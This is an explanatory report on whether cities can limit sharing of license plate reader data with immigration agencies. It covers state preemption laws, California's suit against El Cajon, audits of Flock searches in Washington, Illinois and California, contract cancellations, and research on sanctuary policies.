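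In *City of El Cenizo v. Texas* (2018), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld almost all of the law. The cities argued that federal immigration law lets each local government decide whether to cooperate. Judge Edith Jones wrote that Congress hadn't taken that decision away from the states. In 2022 the Seventh Circuit ruled much the same way against Illinois counties that wanted to hold immigration detainees against their state's wishes. The Texas cities' one clear success was on free speech. The Fifth Circuit wouldn't let Texas punish elected officials for endorsing limits on immigration enforcement, so an Austin council member can still speak in favor of a sanctuary policy that the council can't legally adopt.

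SB 4 doesn't mention plate readers, but a Texas city that forbade its officers to run plate searches for ICE would probably violate it. But the law doesn't require cities to own cameras. Austin let its program end in 2025, and a city that keeps its cameras could delete the records after a few days. Both choices affect every kind of search, so it's harder to call them limits on immigration enforcement.

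Texas prohibits cities from restricting help with federal immigration enforcement. Florida goes further by requiring local police to use their "best efforts" to support it, so a police department might break the law just by neglecting ICE's requests. A federal judge struck down key parts of Florida's 2019 law, but an appeals court threw out that decision in 2023 because the groups that had sued lacked standing.

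Florida's governor can suspend local officials who violate the law, and the threat can be effective. In March 2025, the Fort Myers city council split evenly on a 287(g) agreement for its police, so the proposal failed. The state's attorney general warned the members that they could lose their positions, and they approved the agreement within days.

Home rule rarely changes the outcome. In most states, it lets a city act on local matters until the legislature passes a conflicting law. Some state constitutions, including California's, protect cities' "municipal affairs" more strongly, but judges still decide which affairs are municipal. Huntington Beach relied on that protection to challenge SB 54, California's sanctuary law. A state appeals court ruled against the city in 2020, holding that the law addressed matters of statewide concern and bound the city's police. A court could easily treat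 police data sharing across city lines as a statewide concern too, whether state law expands or limits it.

A state can also take control of a city's police and so avoid a dispute over the city's rules. A board mostly appointed by Missouri's governor runs the Kansas City police, so the city council can't simply order the department to stop sharing license plate reads. In 2025, Missouri passed a law to put the St. Louis police under a similar board.

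A state can also install its own cameras in a city. In 2024, California's governor announced that the state highway patrol would put about 480 Flock cameras in and around Oakland, most of them on city streets. Oakland's leaders welcomed them, but the state controls the contract and the data. If Oakland later decided against plate readers, it could switch off its own cameras but not the state's. Residents would then have to rely on California's law on sharing plate data, which also binds state agencies.

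### When the state requires limits

California's SB 34, a 2015 law, bars public agencies from sharing license plate data "except to another public agency, and only as otherwise permitted by law", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *License Plate Data Sharing Prompts California to Sue City* (2025). The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told police in 2023 that the law prohibits sharing the data with federal agencies and with police in other states. El Cajon, a city near San Diego, openly disregarded his advice, according to KPBS's *CA Attorney General sues El Cajon over license plate reader data* (2025). Bonta sued the city in October 2025, alleging that it had shared data with police in 26 other states, including Texas and Florida.

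Mayor Bill Wells told CalMatters, "We're a sovereign city and we're acting within the law." El Cajon isn't sovereign in any legal sense, and the Huntington Beach ruling makes a home-rule defense look weak. The city could make a better argument from the wording of SB 34, which defines a public agency to include "any city", by saying that this covers Houston. It's more natural to read the definition as a list of California governments, because it begins with "the state", which clearly means California.

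Wells also defended the sharing on practical grounds, saying that El Cajon doesn't share with ICE and that police in other states send back useful information about suspects who have come to the city. That would be a good reason for the legislature to change SB 34, but it doesn't let a city ignore the law. El Cajon also can't control what a Texas department does with the data, including whether the department runs searches for ICE.

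Coffey (2026) reports in *The legal battle between El Cajon and CA AG Rob Bonta* that the case was still in court in late October 2026. If California wins, a judge can order El Cajon to stop sharing the data and punish it for contempt if it refuses. California has no comparable power over the departments in 26 states that received the data.

State limits can also protect a city with similar policies from federal lawsuits. The federal suits against Boston and four New Jersey cities failed for lack of standing because state rules already imposed similar limits. To get the help it wanted in New Jersey, the federal government would first have to defeat the statewide directive that the Third Circuit had upheld in *Ocean County*.

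The same reasoning could help a city that limits access to its cameras. If the Justice Department sued Hartford for refusing to share plate reads with ICE, Hartford could point out that Connecticut law would forbid the sharing even without a city rule. This defense works only where state law also forbids the sharing. If Hartford ignored judicial warrants, state law wouldn't require that refusal, and a court could consider the city's rule on its own.

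A city that relies on this defense also depends on the state keeping its law. If Connecticut repealed its sharing limits, Hartford would have to defend its own rule on the merits. The defense isn't secure yet, because both dismissals were without prejudice, so the government can sue again. ILRC reports that the government appealed the Boston ruling in July and the New Jersey ruling in August.

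## Whether the limits work in practice

A limit on sharing camera data can be legal and still fail, because an outside officer can search a city's cameras in a few seconds without approval from anyone in the city. People who sell, use and study plate readers disagree about whether better controls can fix this.

Vendors and many police chiefs think the limits can work. In their view, each city should decide who may search its cameras, software should block searches that state law forbids, and audits should catch anyone who breaks the rules. UWCHR quotes a June 2025 statement by the chief executive of Flock, one of the vendors: "It is a local decision. Not my decision, and not Flock's decision." Police chiefs often want wide sharing because criminals drive across city and state lines. A newspaper in Evansville, Indiana, found that police in Florida, Texas and elsewhere had repeatedly searched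 the county sheriff's cameras for immigration cases. The sheriff and the city's police chief said they needed outside access to fight crime across jurisdictions and wouldn't restrict it, according to press reports collected by Miller (2025), in *Giannoulias*.

EFF and some city councils think these controls do not address the problem. EFF argues that "human workarounds at every level" undermine any safeguard Flock builds. An officer can type a vague reason, run a search as a favor, or email the results to a friend at ICE, and no sharing setting prevents that. On this view, the only sure way for a city to keep records from outside agencies is not to collect them.

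Tighter settings should bring unlawful searches close to zero if the vendors are right, but EFF's view implies that the searches should continue by other routes.

### Three doors into Washington's cameras

The most detailed evidence comes from UWCHR's October 2025 study. Its researchers sent public records requests to 48 Washington law enforcement agencies known to use Flock, asking for each agency's sharing settings, its network audit, and a second log of searches by its own officers. By publication, 35 jurisdictions had supplied records. The researchers analyzed 31 agencies but had complete data for only 21.

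| Kind of access | How it works | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Front door | The agency shares its cameras directly with the Border Patrol | At least 8 agencies |
| Back door | The Border Patrol searches cameras without the agency's explicit permission | At least 10 agencies |
| Side door | An officer with access searches for an immigration agency | One Washington agency searched for ICE, and police elsewhere ran thousands of immigration-related searches of Washington cameras |

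UWCHR obtained network audits from 22 agencies. The Border Patrol had searched the cameras of 17 of them, and police from other agencies had run immigration-related searches on the cameras of 19.

The Yakima County Sheriff's Office was the only Washington agency that openly searched on ICE's behalf. On May 23, 2025, one of its users ran two searches across 89 networks and gave "ICE" as the reason. UWCHR thinks this almost certainly broke the Keep Washington Working law. Police in Kent, Renton and Richland also ran searches for Homeland Security Investigations. Those searches are harder to judge because Homeland Security Investigations also investigates drug and trafficking crimes, though it had reportedly moved most of its investigators to deportation work by then.

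Three agencies seemed to have avoided both back-door and side-door access: the Kittitas County sheriff and the police in Mount Vernon and Olympia. UWCHR says all three shared only with agencies inside Washington, which would support the vendors' position. But the study's appendix lists out-of-state organizations among those Kittitas shared with, and the county's log covered just one month. A Kent officer's search marked "HSI assist" also reached Mount Vernon's cameras. Olympia is the best example of an agency that avoided both kinds of access, with seven months of logs and no sign of an immigration search.

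The logs didn't show what caused the back-door access, and they couldn't show what officers did with search results. Renton's settings listed 91 organizations that shared cameras with it, but its officers' searches covered up to 6,511 networks, which the log didn't identify.

The reasons officers typed for their searches were also unreliable. Some Border Patrol users wrote "immigration", some wrote "narcotics trafficking", and some wrote only "investigation" or "targeting". A count of immigration searches based on these entries will therefore miss some, and a count of all Border Patrol searches will include ordinary criminal cases.

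Some departments weren't reading their audits, which is a problem for anyone who relies on them. Arlington, Everett, Kent, Medina and Tukwila refused to release their network audits, arguing that the audits weren't public records because the departments had never reviewed them. Sedro-Woolley said it had never run either kind of report.

### Illinois, California and the driver database

Illinois offers better evidence that audits can work. After news of the Texas abortion search, Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias had his office audit 12 local police agencies. In August 2025 he announced that CBP had searched Illinois license plate data through Flock's pilot program, which he said broke the state's 2023 law (Adams, 2025, *Hundreds of police departments use camera company accused of breaking state law*).

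Flock disputed the legal conclusion but accepted much of the criticism. "We clearly communicated poorly," its chief executive wrote, adding that the company hadn't created separate permissions for federal users. It paused its pilots with CBP and Homeland Security Investigations. Flock's legal objection has some basis, because whether a search violates the Illinois law depends on its purpose, and the Associated Press noted that Giannoulias hadn't said CBP was looking for immigration information.

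The problem extended far beyond the 12 agencies. According to a 404 Media report that Miller excerpts, records from Boulder, Colorado, show that CBP ran at least 118 searches in a month, each covering at least 6,315 networks. A small audit by an official outside the police had helped end access to cameras across the country.

In California, an advocacy group called Oakland Privacy obtained a log of one month's searches of the Riverside County sheriff's license plate cameras. The Markup's *California police are illegally sharing license plate data with ICE* (2025) counted more than 100 violations of state law in the log by agencies in Southern California. Ten agencies had searched on behalf of ICE, and the sheriffs of Orange and San Diego counties had also searched on behalf of CBP or the Border Patrol. Under the attorney general's reading of SB 34, even searches for federal drug cases would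 be illegal.

However, the log records only the reason for a search, and an officer who typed "HSI" may not have passed anything on. The Riverside sheriff's office said its four searches marked "hsinvest" were for its own narcotics work, but admitted that some of its deputies' entries didn't follow its policy. A reader of the log could also easily miss searches made for federal agencies. Of about 491,000 queries between April 28 and May 30, more than 64,000, or 13%, gave a reason as vague as "investigation" or "criminal justice". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy found these more disturbing than the openly federal searches, since nobody could tell what they were for.

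Washington State's driver database has the same weakness as the cameras. Users can find a car's owner from part of a plate number, or list everyone with a license at a given address. The state already required users to certify that they followed its rules on permitted uses. Even so, some of the federal searches that a reporter exposed in 2025 had led to immigration arrests.

The licensing department told advocates that it had suspended the federal accounts because the agencies hadn't submitted their certifications. It didn't close the accounts permanently. UWCHR couldn't determine whether an agency could regain access by submitting the missing certification. If so, the suspension would be a weak protection against ICE.

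### Audits since Flock's changes

Flock made regular audits of searches mandatory a year after it put federal users in a separate category, according to *Flock Safety mandates new audits for license-plate camera searches* (Minor, Rankin and Lauer, 2026). The requirement at least addresses the problem of departments that never audited their searches.

San Francisco comes closest to a before-and-after test. Between 2024 and 2025, agencies in other states searched its cameras 1.6 million times. In June 2026, the police department announced that an internal audit had found 299 illegal inquiries over a year (Vân Neely, Fahmy and Rivano Barros, 2026, *Feds ‘improperly’ accessed S.F. license-plate surveillance data, audit finds*).

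The first number counts all out-of-state searches, while the second counts those the department identified as improper. That difference alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap, so closing outside access probably prevented most of the unlawful searches.

Accounts of the remaining 299 searches differ. Vân Neely and colleagues write that federal and out-of-state agencies searched the data themselves. *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies* (Bradley, 2026) describes searches made on those agencies' behalf. If Bradley is right, these were side-door searches, which would remain possible even if San Francisco closed every outside account. Police Chief Derrick Lew said immigration agencies hadn't directly accessed the data, but his statement doesn't rule out another officer passing it to them.

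The limits appear to work less well further north. *NorCal ALPR Audit Pt. 1*, published in November 2026 by Secure Justice, an Oakland group that campaigns against surveillance, examined ten California agencies and found that out-of-state or federal agencies had searched the license plate cameras of nine. In Rohnert Park, out-of-state and federal agencies ran 665,365 of the 1,924,949 outside searches, or 34.6%. In Auburn, Houston's police department ran more searches than any California agency did.

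These figures are strong evidence that some California police ignored state law, but weak evidence about Flock's recent changes. The logs cover from one to about 55 months, so many of the searches may be years old. Secure Justice compares percentages instead of adding the totals because a single search can appear in many agencies' logs. Napa's log had no unlawful searches, but it covered only April 2026, not the 2023 through 2025 period the group had requested.

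The Atlanta Police Department audited its own officers' Flock searches and flagged about 79 of 115,578 for further review (Abusaid, 2026, *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers*). In November, the department announced a revised policy, monthly audits and refresher training, and said it would finish investigating the flagged searches within 60 days (95.5 WSB, 2026, *Atlanta police audit finds majority of Flock searches complied with policy*).

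Atlanta's rate of 0.07% probably means that most officers follow the rules. But if an officer runs a search for someone else and enters a plausible reason and a real case number, an auditor may have no way to tell. The rate also does not cover outside agencies.

The vendors therefore have a good argument about front-door and back-door access, where settings control who can log in. EFF has the better argument about side-door access, because a city can't supervise every officer who is allowed to search. Flock's offense filters and mandatory audits are more relevant to that problem, but they date from August 2026, and the audits from San Francisco and Northern California mostly cover earlier searches.

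### Taking the cameras down

By August 30, 2026, Secure Justice had counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). Of these, 165 did so in 2026, including 90 in August. Their reasons included cost and police misuse as well as data sharing.

Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* uses a broad count that includes suspensions and decisions not to renew. It dates them from the vote or announcement, not from when the cameras stopped working. Curl (2026) reports in *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide* that the ACLU had counted more than 55 localities that dropped Flock over the year to July, when the Los Angeles police also dropped the company.

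Flock replies that in 2026 it signed about ten new cities for every one that didn't renew, but it hasn't published the numbers. If it counted losses the way Secure Justice does, that ratio would mean it gained around 1,600 cities in eight months, a third of the 5,000 or so communities that use its products. That seems unlikely, so Flock is probably counting losses more narrowly. The network may still be growing, but cancellations matter for residents of the cities that cancel.

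San Diego's council voted 7–0 on November 16, 2026, to end its Flock program, which had run since 2023. It also voted 5–2 to withdraw permission for the city's camera-equipped streetlights, but kept dozens of other police surveillance technologies. *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026), an NBC 7 report reposted by the refugee advocacy group PANA, describes how support for the program collapsed.

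A local scandal decided the outcome. Two council members changed sides after learning that police had used the cameras to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim with whom he allegedly had an inappropriate relationship. The department said internal affairs had used plate readers in six misconduct investigations and that its policy allowed this. A third member had changed sides in October, so opponents now had enough votes to override a veto, and the mayor said he wouldn't use one.

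A filter against ICE would not have helped in that case. People debating federal access tend to overlook this advantage of removing the cameras. San Diego also had experience with this. According to PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), the city agreed to spend $30 million on smart streetlights a decade earlier, and public opposition ended the project.

Canceling a contract doesn't always stop the cameras from recording. After Evanston, Illinois, canceled its contract with Flock, the company reinstalled cameras and the city covered them up. *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer* (Hughes, 2026) reports that other police departments have had to unplug or remove cameras because the company ignored their requests.

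### What police lose without plate readers

The downside of removing cameras depends on how many crimes they help solve, and the evidence on this is surprisingly poor given how many roads have them.

Flock has claimed that its products help solve about 10% of reported crime in the United States. The claim comes from *Flock Safety Technologies in Law Enforcement* (2024), which company employees wrote with academics overseeing the work. One of those academics later told 404 Media that he had concerns about it. Police departments often don't record whether a camera made the difference in a case, so an estimate like this depends heavily on what officers remember or choose to report. An arrest that follows a plate search might also have happened without the search.

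Randomized experiments avoid this problem, but the best-known ones tested only plate readers used on patrol. In a 2011 study, Cynthia Lum and colleagues at George Mason University randomly assigned crime hot spots in two neighboring Virginia jurisdictions to patrols with plate readers or to ordinary policing. The readers had no detectable effect on crime. A later trial in Vallejo, California, found that patrol cars with readers were 140% better at detecting stolen cars, though more than a third of the alerts were misreads.

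These results are compatible. License plate readers are good at recognizing a stolen car when it passes, but that may happen too rarely to deter thieves. Neither experiment tested the use detectives now value most, which is searching weeks of records from thousands of cameras when they have only a description of the car. UWCHR calls the cameras' effectiveness disputed and lists a 2025 evaluation of a major expansion among the research that questions it.

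Plate readers seem very likely to help police solve some serious crimes that they otherwise would not. It is unclear how many, and the 10% figure deserves little weight. The cancellations may provide better evidence, because researchers can now compare how many cases police solve in cities that dropped the cameras and in similar cities that kept them.

The uncertainty matters much less for a city that keeps its cameras and blocks immigration searches, because its detectives can still search their own data. If the city also leaves National Lookup, they lose quick access to distant cameras, which could hurt cases where the suspect has fled across the country. But most crime is local, and in-state sharing preserves much of the benefit.

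### Sanctuary policies, deportations and crime

Researchers have better evidence on sanctuary policies in general. In *Sanctuary policies reduce deportations without increasing crime* (2020), the political scientist David Hausman compared counties before and after they adopted such policies between 2010 and 2015. He used ICE's deportation records and FBI crime data, and his comparison group was counties that hadn't adopted a policy yet or never did.

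Hausman found that local sanctuary policies reduced deportations by about a third. Deportations of people with no criminal convictions fell by half, while deportations of people with violent convictions didn't measurably change. The policies had no detectable effect on crime.

This is good evidence that refusing to help ICE can protect people, even though ICE is still free to look for them itself. It also counts against the Justice Department's claim that sanctuary policies endanger the public. But counties didn't adopt these policies at random, and a study that finds no detectable change in crime can't rule out a small one.

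*Do sanctuary policies increase crime?* (2022), another county-level study, also found no increase in crime. In a 2021 study of crime victims, the sociologists Ricardo Martínez-Schuldt and Daniel Martínez found that Latinos were more likely to report violent crime to the police after their area adopted a sanctuary policy. Their data ended in 2004, but the result supports the argument that immigrants avoid police who work with immigration agents.

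The one-third figure does not apply to plate readers. The policies Hausman studied mostly stopped jails from holding people for ICE. A jail handover gives ICE someone already in custody, while a plate read gives it only a place to start looking. ICE can also replace a city's plate data with purchased data more easily than it can replace a jail handover. Limiting plate readers therefore probably prevents fewer deportations than a jail policy does, though there doesn't seem to be a comparable estimate for plate readers.

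### Who enforces the limits

Reporters, academics, campaigners and a state official acting on news reports uncovered most of the violations in Washington, Illinois and California. The consequences depended on whether anyone had the power and the will to punish the violators.

California has had the most time to enforce its limits. A state audit in 2020 found that police weren't complying with the state's 2015 law, and in 2023 civil liberties groups identified 71 agencies that had broken it. Attorney General Bonta responded that year with his guidance to police. When The Markup published the Riverside findings in June 2025, Brian Hofer, who runs Secure Justice, said the attorney general needed "to start litigating". Bonta sued El Cajon four months later.

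California residents harmed by a violation of the law can also sue to recover at least $2,500, but first they have to find out that someone searched for their car and show that the search harmed them. A lawsuit can still change a department's behavior. In 2022, the Marin County sheriff settled one by agreeing to stop sharing plate data with federal and out-of-state agencies.

Illinois's 2023 law set no specific penalty, so the state had fewer ways to enforce it. Giannoulias's office said in August 2025 that it was investigating Flock and talking to the state attorney general. So far, the practical consequences have come from cities such as Evanston and from Flock, which cut off agencies that had broken their declarations.

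Washington's attorney general can sue local governments that help with immigration enforcement, and sued Adams County in March 2025 over its sheriff's general cooperation with federal agents, not over plate readers. The state had no plate-reader law until a year later, so the departments in the UWCHR study had not broken one, though some may have broken the Keep Washington Working Act.

For now, a police department that breaks the rules on sharing license plate data is more likely to lose its cameras than to pay a fine. The public record contains lawsuits, suspended accounts and canceled contracts, but no obvious example of a state fining a department for sharing this data with ICE. The newer penalties in New Mexico, Connecticut and Oregon took effect only in 2026.
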